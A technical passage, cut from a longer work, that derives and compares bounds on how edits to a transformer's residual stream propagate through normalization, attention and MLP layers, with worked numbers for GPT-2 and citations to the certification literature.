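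Zhou, Parger and colleagues (2025), in *Terminal Velocity Matching*, add ε to the mean, but they only need to show that RMSNorm has some finite Lipschitz constant, for use in image generators. Their proof bounds the square of each Jacobian entry by 2/ε. Summing over all d² entries and taking the square root gives a bound of d√(2/ε), or about 343,000 for the same d and ε, which is valid but over a thousand times larger than necessary. They also describe LayerNorm as not Lipschitz and replace it with RMSNorm. But the property that matters is the presence of ε, as Qi and colleagues explain. Both kinds of normalization have a finite constant with an ε and unlimited sensitivity near zero without one.

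A smaller constant doesn't necessarily give a better certificate. In *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026) replace RMSNorm with a function that divides x by its RMS, multiplies by 0.1 and applies tanh. They prove that the operator norm of its Jacobian is at most a tenth of RMSNorm's at the same point. But for typical coordinates the outputs are also about ten times smaller, and training can compensate with larger weights downstream. The proof also leaves out ε, so the bound is relative to a norm that is unbounded near zero.

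### Keeping the residual vector away from zero

The factor of 316 applies to vectors with an RMS well below √ε ≈ 0.003, which for d = 768 means a length well below 0.09. If every vector in the region has length at least ρ, the constant falls to at most √d · max|γ|/ρ. For ρ = 50 this is 0.55 · max|γ|, about 570 times smaller.

There is a small gap in this argument, because the straight line from x to x + δ might pass close to zero even if both ends are far from it. The following inequality for RMSNorm without weights closes the gap, since it uses only the two ends:

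‖N(x + δ) − N(x)‖ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖ / √(‖x‖ · ‖x + δ‖)

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. If x has length at least ρ and the edit has length at most c < ρ, then the edited vector has length at least ρ − c.

This inequality bounds both terms together without using the read gain, so for a near-null direction it is better to bound them separately. Suppose the certificate covers removals of components up to 2 from vectors of length at least 50, again with d = 768 and a read gain of 0.025 at the unembedding. The direct term is at most 0.028. The rescaling factor is at most 1.0008, but we can't assume in the proof that the largest logit is 15. If the longest row of the centered unembedding has length 4, a logit could differ from the average by as much as √768 × 4 = 111, and rescaling could change it by 0.08% of that, or 0.089. The tolerance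 η for an edit just before the final normalization is then about 0.12, three quarters of which comes from rescaling.

All of this needs a proof that the lower bound ρ holds, and not only where the edit takes place. Every later sublayer normalizes again, so the certificate needs a lower bound at each of them, for the edited run as well as the original one. (In LayerNorm models, the bound has to be on the length of the centered vector.)

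The easiest case is a regional certificate, which can require a minimum length at every normalization in the unedited run. The proof then proceeds forward, layer by layer. At each layer, the measured length minus the largest possible change to the vector so far, from the edit and its secondary changes, is a lower bound on the length in the edited run. This bound limits the response of the next sublayer. If the largest possible change reaches the measured length, the argument fails and only the ε bound is left.

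A certificate for all inputs is harder. Before the first layer of GPT-2, the residual vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million such sums, few enough for a computer to check them all. After the first attention layer, the vector depends on the whole preceding text. A proof could use the maximum length of the vector each sublayer can write, but it would have to allow for that vector pointing directly opposite to x. If x starts with length 50 and each sublayer can write a vector of length 20, the lower bound on the length of x falls to zero after three sublayers.

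On ordinary text, the residual vector's length is usually well above zero. Byun and colleagues describe how this length tends to grow with depth in pre-normalization models, so an edit of fixed size becomes a smaller part of the vector at later layers. However, these observations describe typical activations and don't establish a lower bound on the length.

The first token is an extreme case. In GPT-2 Medium, where d is 1,024, Baroni and colleagues found that its residual vector grows from a length of about 500 to about 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. At 3,600 the normalization's constant is only 0.009 times the largest weight, so adding a small vector there has very little effect. But removing a massive activation, one of those weakly read coordinates with very large values, makes every other reading ten times larger if that coordinate holds 99% of the squared length.

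### Entropy neurons

Trained models use the rescaling term. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Small that write into the near-null directions of the unembedding. These are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy (the spread) of the model's output distribution. A neuron here is one entry in an MLP's hidden layer, and its output is a fixed vector multiplied by its activation.

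These neurons had puzzled earlier researchers because they move all the logits by nearly the same amount, yet their output vectors are unusually long even though training penalizes large weights. To find them, Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each last-layer neuron's output vector by the unembedding, adjusted for the vectors' lengths, and computed the variance across the vocabulary. They picked six neurons in GPT-2 Small with long output vectors and low variance.

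They then tested whether the effect of these neurons passes through the final normalization. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the loss at each token.
2. Replace the neuron's activation with its average over a reference dataset, and record the loss again. The average absolute change in loss is the total effect.
3. Make the same replacement, but keep LayerNorm's divisor at the value from the first run. The average absolute change is now the direct effect.

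In the third step LayerNorm still subtracts the new mean, so only the rescaling is missing. The experiment compared the six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer on 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects were about the same for the random neurons, but for the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

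They repeated the analysis in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B, and found neurons of this kind in every model. They calculated the share of the effect due to normalization as one minus the ratio of direct to total effect. They reported a share of about 80% for GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% for the Pythia and Gemma models. These percentages are a little hard to interpret because they come from absolute changes in loss, and a direct effect and a rescaling effect that push the loss in opposite directions would partly cancel in the total.

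The neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. The clearest example in GPT-2 Small is neuron 2378 in the last layer. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose where it was confidently wrong. In one passage the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

The neuron's effect is largest on repeated text. Capping it during the repetition of 100 tokens of web text, at its average from the first pass, reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Part of the neuron's input comes from attention heads in the middle layers that detect repetition. Forcing one of these heads to attend only to the first token made the neuron much less active. So an edit several layers earlier could alter the model's confidence through this neuron, even if the certificate's own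 direction is not involved.

Small changes along the last dozen directions of GPT-2 Small's unembedding may still be safe. But deleting those directions would also delete what these neurons write, and the direct term would capture almost none of the effect.

### Models without LayerNorm

The rescaling term disappears if the divisor is a constant. Baroni and colleagues produced versions of all four GPT-2 models, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with constant divisors. They replaced each LayerNorm's divisor with its average value at the moment of replacement, so that only linear operations remained. Replacing all the divisors at once ruins the model, so they replaced them one at a time with a few steps of fine-tuning in between, starting with the MLP LayerNorms and ending with the final normalization. An extra training penalty kept the sizes of the residual vectors similar across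 positions. The process took 300 steps for the smallest model, or about 157 million tokens, and 800 steps for the largest.

For comparison, they fine-tuned normal copies of the models for the same number of steps. The table gives the loss of the LayerNorm-free models on the kind of web text used for fine-tuning and on the Pile, a more varied collection. They filtered out Pile sequences containing tokens that never appear in the fine-tuning data.

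| Model | Loss on web text | Increase over the fine-tuned copy | Loss on the filtered Pile | Increase over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.080 | 0.067 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.764 | 0.025 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.638 | 0.014 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.505 | 0.025 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

These drawbacks are small, but longer fine-tuning didn't remove them. The entropy neurons stopped working, as the explanation of Stolfo and colleagues predicts. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the top three entropy neurons with their averages lowered the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by about 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same replacement had no measurable effect on either. The neurons still have long output vectors that point into the near-null space, but nothing downstream responds to their length.

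The LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Medium is also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original. Losing the entropy neurons is probably only part of the reason. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the LayerNorm-free version, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. The entropy neurons of GPT-2 XL also behaved differently from those of the smaller models, so this explanation may not fully hold for larger models.

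A fixed divisor σ helps a certificate most at the last step, where an edit that changes the final residual vector by av changes the logits by exactly aWv/σ. The read gain then limits this change for every input, regardless of the length of x or the share along v. In the earlier example, a σ of 1.8 (the RMS of a vector of length 50) would give a tolerance of 0.028 instead of 0.12. The error in the frozen estimate of a head's effect on the logits also falls from 49% to zero.

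Removing LayerNorm helps less inside the model. Each sublayer then receives the edit only as a direct term, but attention and the MLPs still respond to it nonlinearly. Baroni and colleagues have some indirect evidence that this nonlinearity matters. They tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to predict the effect of swapping one activation for another. Researchers had often blamed its errors on LayerNorm, but it was no more accurate in the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Small than in the normal one.

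Removing LayerNorm also removes a limit that the certificate could use. With normalization, the vector that a sublayer receives has length at most √d before the weights and bias, however large the residual stream becomes. This limit matters most for dot-product attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant, so a Lipschitz bound can hold only for inputs within some region. Without normalization, a proof has to find another way to limit the inputs, and on rare inputs there may be no reasonable limit. On the unfiltered Pile, the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 but a median of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Three samples out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the difference, with losses of up to 5 million on single tokens. In each sample, the failure occurred around tabs, line breaks or control characters in combinations missing from the fine-tuning data.

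A certificate for one of these models wouldn't apply to the original GPT-2 either, because fine-tuning changed all the weights, slightly shrank the near-null space of the unembedding and disabled a mechanism the original uses. Someone who wants the simpler proof would have to deploy the LayerNorm-free model. So far, researchers have applied the method only to the GPT-2 family.

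## The bound through an attention layer

Each head of an attention layer turns every normalized residual vector into a query q, a key k and a value u (v already stands for the edited direction). The head compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. An edit can change this output through the values or through the weights. The weights are harder to bound because the head multiplies queries by keys, so the effect of a small change in one is proportional to the length of the other.

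The derivation starts from limits ‖Δq‖, ‖Δk‖ and ‖Δu‖ on how far any token's query, key and value can move. If the attention layer comes directly after the edit, each limit is the direct term plus the rescaling term for that matrix. For later layers, the limits must also include secondary changes.

### From queries and keys to attention weights

The score of a key for a query is q·k/√d_head, where d_head is the number of entries in each vector (64 in GPT-2 Small). The edit changes the dot product by Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so no score moves by more than

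β = (‖Δq‖‖k‖ + ‖q‖‖Δk‖ + ‖Δq‖‖Δk‖) / √d_head

where each length is the largest over all tokens. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) uses the same split without the last product, which is negligible for very small changes.

The softmax turns one query's scores into weights p₁, p₂ and so on. Suppose the scores move in a straight line from their old values to their new ones over one unit of time. If score j shifts by Δs_j in total, weight j changes at the rate p_j(Δs_j − m), where m is the average of all the shifts, weighted by p. The absolute rates add up to the average distance of the shifts from m, again weighted by p. That is at most the standard deviation of the shifts, which is at most half the gap between the largest and smallest shift. Since every shift lies between −β and β, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most β.

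For example, suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5, and one score rises by 0.1 while the other falls by 0.1. The weights become about 0.55 and 0.45, a total change of 0.0997, which is within the limit of 0.1.

The limit is loose only when β is large. The edit multiplies the odds of any group of tokens against the rest by at most e^(2β), so the total change is at most 2·tanh(β/2). This is close to β when β is small and never exceeds 2.

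The limit can also be loose for particular weights. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, proves that for very small changes the worst ratio of total weight change to largest score change is exactly

θ(p) = 4 × the largest value of P(1 − P)

where P is the combined weight of any group of tokens. If some group holds exactly half the weight, θ is 1. If a single token holds 90%, θ is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are uneven, but they split into equal halves, so θ is still 1.

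Emadi trained three GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters for 2,000 steps and sampled their attention weights during training. The average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, yet the median θ stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer. Only a minority of tokens had a much smaller θ. These early-training results suggest that replacing the constant 1 with θ will do little to tighten a certificate that covers the worst token.

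Other published constants for this step are larger. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021) and *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) both use 2. Using 2 here would double the part of the bound that comes from the weights.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves a smaller constant, 1/2, but only for changes in the scores and weights measured by the same norm. The change in the weights is then at most half the change in the scores. This holds for every ℓp norm, a family that includes the sum of absolute values (p = 1), Euclidean length (p = 2) and the largest absolute value (p = ∞). Many papers had assumed a constant of 1 for Euclidean length. Nair also shows that 1/2 can't be lowered, because softmax reaches it for p = 1 and p = ∞ and comes arbitrarily close for every p in between.

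The certificate needs a limit on the sum of the absolute weight changes, given a limit on the largest score change. Suppose 100 tokens have equal weights, and half the scores rise by β while half fall by β. The absolute score changes sum to 100β, so Nair's constant for p = 1 gives a bound of 50β on the total weight change, although the actual total is about β.

### From weights to the layer's output

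The head's output changes by

Σ (new weight × change in value) + Σ (change in weight × old value)

where each sum runs over the tokens the head can see. The new weights sum to 1, so the first sum is an average of value changes and is no longer than the largest ‖Δu‖.

The changes in the weights sum to zero. Subtracting the same vector from every value therefore leaves the second sum unchanged, and it makes sense to subtract the center of the smallest ball that contains all the values. If r is the radius of that ball, the second sum has length at most βr. Together,

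change in the head's output ≤ βr + ‖Δu‖

Anything that all the values share, including a value bias, does not affect r. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so its single attention weight is always 1 and its output changes by at most ‖Δu‖.

The output matrix then maps each head's result into the residual stream. One limit for the whole layer is the sum, over heads, of each head's limit times the operator norm of that head's part of the matrix. Another is the square root of the sum of the squared head limits, times the operator norm of the full matrix. Both are valid, so a certificate can use the smaller.

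Some models also multiply each head's output by a gate, a number computed from the normalized residual vector. The gate's weights are then another read-in matrix and belong in the stack. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) bounds such a layer for sigmoid gates, whose slope is at most 1/4. A shift of t in the gate's input changes the head's contribution by at most t/4 of its ungated length, times any fixed scale on the gate.

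### One head with numbers

In the earlier example, an edit removes a component of at most 2 from residual vectors of length at least 50, with d = 768. The model uses RMSNorm and has no biases. Suppose v has a read gain of 0.025 at the head's query, key and value matrices, whose operator norms are 4, 4 and 2, and the head's part of the output matrix has an operator norm of 2.

The direct term is at most 0.028 for each of the query, key and value vectors, and the rescaling adds at most 0.08% of the vector's length. The bound therefore also needs limits on these lengths. A regional certificate can require queries and keys no longer than 10 and values no longer than 4, with these limits checked during the forward pass. A proof without that check has to use the operator norms. The normalized vector has length √768 = 27.7, so with an operator norm of 4, a query could be as long as 4 × 27.7 = 111.

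| Quantity | With checked lengths | With operator norms |
|---|---|---|
| Largest query or key | 10 | 111 |
| Radius r of the values | 4 | 55 |
| ‖Δq‖ and ‖Δk‖ | 0.036 | 0.117 |
| ‖Δu‖ | 0.031 | 0.072 |
| Score change β | 0.090 | 3.2 |
| Change in the head's output | 0.39 | 102 |
| Change written to the residual stream | 0.78 | 205 |

In the right-hand column, no edit could move this head's output by much more than 111. A limit of 102 therefore rules out almost nothing, even though the read gain is the same as in the middle column. A small read gain limits how far the queries and keys move, but not the lengths that multiply those movements.

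In the middle column, 0.36 of the 0.39 comes from the attention weights and 0.03 from the values. Reducing the read gain to a tenth of its current value would lower the head's limit only to 0.11, just over a quarter of 0.39, because the rescaling term stays the same.

In a layer with twelve such heads, an edit of length 2 could change the layer's output by a length of up to 9.3. If the full output matrix has an operator norm of 3, the alternative formula gives a bound of 4.0. In both cases, the change can point in any direction the heads write to, including directions that the next sublayer reads strongly.

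### What cancels

The softmax argument used only half the gap between the largest and smallest score shift, so adding the same amount to all of a query's scores changes nothing, as with the logits. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that a key bias in a model like GPT-2 shifts the scores in this way.

The same reasoning applies to a change in the query. Only differences in Δq·k between keys matter, so the bound can use the radius of the keys instead of their length. If the keys in the example lie within 4 of a common center, β falls from 0.090 to 0.063. Castin and colleagues give a version of their bound that similarly uses the distances between tokens.

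Adding the same vector 2v at every token benefits even more. The direct term moves all the keys in the same direction, by amounts that differ only because normalization divides each residual vector by its own length. If the edited vectors have lengths between 50 and 60, the keys move by 0.023 to 0.028. Only the deviation from the midpoint counts, and that is at most 0.0023, about a twelfth of the original limit. The rescaling term doesn't cancel this way. Removals don't benefit either, since the component being removed differs between tokens and can change sign.

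An edit at a single token has less effect on the tokens after it. In the next attention layer, their queries are unchanged and only their score for the edited token shifts. If that score shifts by β, the gap between the largest and smallest shift is β rather than 2β, so the attention weights change by at most β/2. The change in the edited token's value vector is also scaled by the attention weight on that token. Earlier tokens can't attend to the edited token, so the edit doesn't affect them.

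### Rotary position encoding

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotation preserves length. For example, a quarter turn sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. The rotation is linear, so it also rotates Δq without changing its length. The lengths in the formula for β therefore stay the same, and the bound holds without a new term.

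Rotation weakens the cancellations. Two keys that both move by (0.01, 0) before the rotation may move by (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) after it, so their scores shift by different amounts. A key bias no longer drops out, for the same reason. The radius of the keys must be computed from the rotated keys, which may be more spread out than the originals.

Any additional scaling of the scores multiplies β by the same factor. *AdaRoPE* (2026), for example, studies factors that differ between heads and depend on context length. A certificate for such a model must use the largest factor possible for the inputs it covers.

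### What query-key normalization adds

Some models normalize each query and key before comparing them. With RMSNorm over 64 coordinates and weights of 1, every query and key has a length of at most 8, whatever the input. In the right-hand column of the table, this would replace 111 with 8.

Normalizing the queries and keys also removes the rescaling term from the scores, but not the direct term, in models without query or key biases. If the edit makes the normalization of the residual vector scale everything up by 0.08%, the raw query (the query before its own normalization) also grows by 0.08%, and the second normalization undoes this growth.

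But dividing by the length of the raw query can magnify a small change. By the inequality for RMSNorm, a direct change of 0.028 moves the normalized query by at most 0.022 if the raw query has length 10, and by at most 0.46 if it has length 0.5. Raw queries are short when the residual vector lies mostly in directions that the query matrix reads weakly. A certificate therefore needs a lower bound on the raw lengths of the queries and keys in every head, just as it needs one for the residual vector.

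Without such a lower bound, the limit again depends on ε. Qi and colleagues proposed a design that scales queries and keys to unit length, and Nair improves the constant in their bound. This constant contains a factor of 1/√ε and grows with the square of the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁵ and every other factor equal to 1, the improved bound is still about 317 million. These designs usually also multiply the scores by a learned scale. *ROAD* (2026) clamps this scale during training to keep its bound finite. In a trained model, the scale is a known number.

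### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

β depends on the lengths of the queries and keys, which attention itself does not limit. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) prove that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, in any ℓp norm.

The proof uses a token whose vector is zero. Its attention scores are all zero, so it attends equally to every token and outputs their average. Moving the vector slightly away from zero shifts attention weight from some tokens to others, and the output changes more the farther apart those tokens are.

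Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 0, R and −R, there is no mask, and the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. The output at the first token is 0. Its derivative with respect to that token's own vector is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Kim and colleagues also show that adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't keep the derivative bounded.

One proposed variant of attention has a global Lipschitz constant because it replaces the dot product with a squared distance and uses the same matrix for queries and keys. That constant can't be used to certify an existing model that uses dot-product attention. In a pre-normalization transformer, the inputs to attention are bounded, which already guarantees a finite constant, but the right-hand column of the table shows that this constant can be too large to be useful.

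### The worst token and the whole sequence

All the bounds so far limit the largest change in any token's output, given the largest change in any token's input. Most bounds in the literature instead use the change in the whole sequence, measured as the square root of the sum of every token's squared change. The choice of measure greatly affects how the bound depends on the number of tokens, n.

For attention with a causal mask, which is the kind in GPT-2, Castin and colleagues prove that the whole-sequence constant is at most

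√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)

Here V is the value matrix, A is KᵀQ/√d_head, where K and Q are the key and query matrices, and R is the largest length of an input vector. Without a mask, the paper's formula has 4n + 1 in place of n + 1. For long texts, the constant grows like √n.

In the example head, ‖V‖ is 2, ‖A‖ is at most 4 × 4/8 = 2 and R is 27.7. With n = 1,000, the formula gives about 168,000. Emadi's bound for the worst token has no factor of n, and for one head before the output matrix it is

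‖V‖ · (1 + 2‖Q‖‖K‖R²/√d_head)

This gives about 6,100 for the same head, at any length of text.

The factor of √n arises when many tokens attend to the same one. If 100 tokens attend only to the first token, which can attend only to itself, then moving that token's value by 1 moves all 101 outputs by 1. The largest change at any single token is 1, but the norm of the change across the whole sequence is √101, or about 10. Castin and colleagues use inputs of this kind to prove that growth like √n is unavoidable in the worst case. The result requires n to be below a threshold that depends on the weights and the size of the inputs, but real texts never reach that threshold in trained models.

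A certificate limits the logits at each position separately, so the worst-token measure suits it better. The whole-sequence measure also loosens the bound when the edit applies at every token. A change of length 2 at each of 1,000 tokens has a whole-sequence length of 63, which is then multiplied by the larger constant. Emadi points out that converting a bound from one measure to the other can introduce a factor of √n, so the whole-sequence constant may depend on length even when the worst-token bound doesn't.

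Castin and colleagues also give a whole-sequence bound that does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially with ‖A‖R² and is about 10^1,338 in the example. Changing the architecture is more effective. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* gives a whole-sequence bound independent of n for Sinkhorn attention, which also normalizes the total weight each token receives, so the tokens cannot all attend to a single token.

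Castin and colleagues also measured the whole-sequence constant on real text. They took ten passages of every even length from 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset, and recorded the inputs to individual attention layers. At each input, they estimated the operator norm of the layer's Jacobian by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose until the growth factor settles.

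In BERT, with and without a causal mask, and in a randomly initialized GPT-2, the constant grew roughly like n^(1/4), so making the text 16 times longer about doubled it. Growth like √n would have quadrupled it. The constant grew like √n on inputs the researchers constructed to be difficult. For BERT these inputs were about as large as real ones, but for the random GPT-2 they had to be several times larger.

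The pretrained GPT-2 was an exception, because its constant could grow faster than √n even on ordinary text. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a fixed R, because GPT-2's learned position embeddings make the typical size of the normalized inputs change with the length of the text. Extrapolating with n^(1/4) from measurements on short GPT-2 prompts could therefore seriously underestimate the constant on longer ones.

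### Bounds that use the attention weights

Castin and colleagues' formula depends on the weight matrices and the size of the inputs, but not on where the head is attending. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include this. For one head on a given input, they bound the operator norm of the Jacobian by

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖M)

P is the matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix of input vectors, and M is the largest operator norm of the softmax's Jacobian over all queries. If a query's two largest weights are p₁ and p₂, the norm of its Jacobian is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). Nair's proof implies the simpler bound 2p₁(1 − p₁), and a standard theorem about eigenvalues gives the bound p₁.

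For attention weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the true norm is 0.138. The bound from Yudin and colleagues is 0.144, the simpler bound is 0.18, and the eigenvalue theorem gives 0.9. Yudin and colleagues compared the three bounds using attention weights that ViT-L, a large vision transformer, produced on ImageNet images.

| Limit on the softmax norm | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) | 0.035 |
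| 2p₁(1 − p₁) | 0.85 |
| p₁ | 20.19 |

A relative error of 0.035 means that the bound was on average 3.5% above the true norm, while 20.19 means that it was on average about 21 times the true norm. These errors are for the softmax alone. The bound for the whole head also multiplies several operator norms together, each of which can make it looser.

The factor ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n, so this bound is looser than the √n formula for very long sequences. But at ViT-L's length of 196 tokens, it was tighter than the earlier bounds that Yudin and colleagues tested. They also improve Castin and colleagues' formula for unmasked attention by a factor of up to √3.

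In their Euclidean measure, a head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens is very insensitive, with a softmax norm of 1/n. Emadi's θ is close to 1 for the same head. Both values are correct because the two measure the size of a score change differently. Moving every score by β has a Euclidean length of β√n, but the largest change to any one score is only β. A near-null edit at every token can move all the scores at once, so spreading attention evenly doesn't protect against it.

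Concentrated attention helps in both measures, but a certificate can't rely on the weights from the unedited run alone, because the edit changes them. The limit on the odds bounds that change. Suppose a token in the example holds 90% of a query's weight. With β = 0.09, its odds can fall from 9 to 1 to no less than 7.5 to 1, so it keeps at least 88% of the weight throughout the change. θ therefore never exceeds 0.41, and this query's weights move by at most 0.037 in total instead of 0.09.

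## The bound through an MLP

An ungated MLP, the kind in GPT-2, is easier to bound than attention because it never multiplies together two different values read from the residual stream. It multiplies the normalized residual vector by an input matrix W_in and adds a bias, which gives one number per neuron, called the pre-activation. It then applies a fixed activation function to each pre-activation separately and multiplies the resulting vector by an output matrix W_out.

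An edit changes the vector of pre-activations by some Δh, whose length is at most the direct term plus the rescaling term for W_in. The bias cancels. If the activation function is nowhere steeper than L, each neuron's output moves at most L times as far as its pre-activation. W_out then stretches the combined change by at most its operator norm:

‖Δout‖ ≤ ‖W_out‖ · L · ‖Δh‖

*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* proves the usual version of the bound, which replaces ‖Δh‖ with ‖W_in‖ times the change in the input. That version would not account for the small read gain of a near-null direction.

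In the running example (removing a component of at most 2 from vectors of length at least 50), the direct term is at most 0.028. Suppose W_in has an operator norm of 6 and no bias, W_out has an operator norm of 5, and the activation function is GELU, with L = 1.129. The pre-activation vector's length is at most 27.7 × 6 = 166, and rescaling changes the vector by at most 0.08% of its length, or 0.133. Adding the direct term gives 0.161, so the output changes by at most 5 × 1.129 × 0.161 = 0.91. If the pre-activation vector's length, measured during the forward pass, is at most 30, the bound falls to 0.29.

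### How steep activation functions are

| Function | Steepest slope | Where | Lowest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(0, x) | 1 | any positive x | 0 |
| GELU, x times the normal distribution function Φ(x) | 1.1289 | x = √2 | −0.1289 |
| SiLU, x/(1 + e^(−x)) | 1.0998 | x ≈ 2.40 | −0.0998 |

Luo and colleagues prove the value of GELU's maximum slope. The slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Its derivative is φ(x)(2 − x²), so the slope peaks at x = √2. SiLU's slope peaks where x·tanh(x/2) = 2, and its maximum matches the value in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025). GPT-2 computes GELU with a tanh approximation whose maximum slope is very slightly higher, at 1.1290, so 1.13 is an upper bound for both versions of GELU.

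Some published GELU constants are too low. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) gives 1.084, and *LAWS* (Magarshak, 2026) uses 1.083. *LipsFormer* (2023) gives 1.0998 because it replaces GELU with x·sigmoid(1.702x). This function is SiLU shrunk by the same factor horizontally and vertically, so its maximum slope is the same as SiLU's. A 4% error is tiny compared with the slack elsewhere in these bounds, but a certificate that relies on too low a constant doesn't prove its bound.

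The slope is also easy to confuse with the size of the output. SiLU and GELU never return a number larger in absolute value than their input, so their size constant is 1 even though their slopes exceed 1. *When to Stop Reusing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 1 as SiLU's Lipschitz constant, but 1 is the size constant, which is all the proof needs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) divides GELU by 1.1289 to make its steepest slope 1, but its formula for the MLP's Lipschitz constant then divides the product of the weight norms by 1.1289 again. The second division is correct for a limit on the output's size but not for a limit on its sensitivity.

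### Counting neuron by neuron

The product of norms allows for the worst case at both matrices, even if different neurons are responsible. An alternative is to limit each neuron's contribution and add them up:

‖Δout‖ ≤ Σ (length of the neuron's column in W_out) × L × (largest change in its pre-activation)

Here are two examples with two ReLU neurons.

| Changes in the pre-activations | Columns of W_out | Product of norms | Neuron by neuron |
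|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.3 | (6, 8) and (0.08, −0.06) | 3.0 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | 0.14 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the neuron that moves most has a very short output column. The product of norms multiplies its movement by the length of the other neuron's column, which gives a result 23 times too large. In the second row, the two contributions are perpendicular, so their combined length is less than the sum of their lengths. Only the product of norms accounts for this.

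If m neurons change by the same amount and their columns are perpendicular and equally long, the neuron-wise bound is √m times the product of norms. For the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 Small MLP, that is a factor of about 55. A certificate can use whichever bound is smaller. It can also bound a few neurons with unusually long columns separately, apply the product of norms to the rest, and add the results.

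One can replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices, and take the norm of the product. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the result never exceeds the product of the original matrices' norms if changes are measured by the sum of their coordinates' absolute values or by the largest of those values. For the operator norm used here, the result is smaller only for some matrices, as *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* (2019) notes.

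Both bounds also ignore the sign of the slope. Suppose two pre-activations each rise by 0.1 and the neurons have output weights of 1 and −1. Both bounds give a limit of 0.2. But ReLU never has a negative slope, so neither neuron's output can fall. Their effects therefore have opposite signs, and the true limit is 0.1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives this as the reason the product of norms can be so conservative. Linear relaxations, which enclose the activation function between straight lines, can bring the limit closer to the true one.

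### Neurons that stay off

A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation outputs zero. If its pre-activation is −0.5 and the edit can move it by at most 0.01, it outputs zero with or without the edit, so it can't contribute to the change. We can then delete the neuron's row of W_in and its column of W_out, which never increases either matrix's operator norm. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) uses this to tighten bounds around a given input. In the first row of the table above, deleting the neuron with the long column would lower the product of norms from 3.0 to 0.03.

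The bound can still be partly reduced for a neuron that might switch on. If the neuron's pre-activation is −0.02 and can rise by 0.05, its output reaches at most 0.03, so its effective slope is at most 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) derives these slope limits for each combination of signs.

GELU and SiLU neurons never switch off completely. The certificate can instead use the steepest slope within each neuron's possible input range. For inputs near −5, GELU's slope is about −0.000007, which is negligible, but SiLU's is still −0.027.

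All of this depends on the input. A certificate for many inputs can delete a neuron only if the neuron stays off for all of them, unless the certificate recomputes the list of neurons to delete for each input during the forward pass.

### Gated MLPs

Most current models use a gated MLP, which has two input matrices. Each neuron has a gate reading g and an up reading u, and its output is SiLU(g) × u. This design is called SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted gated variant, with Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral as examples. Gemma uses GELU instead of SiLU.

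Write s for SiLU(g). If an edit changes s by Δs and u by Δu, the neuron's output changes by

Δs·u + s·Δu + Δs·Δu

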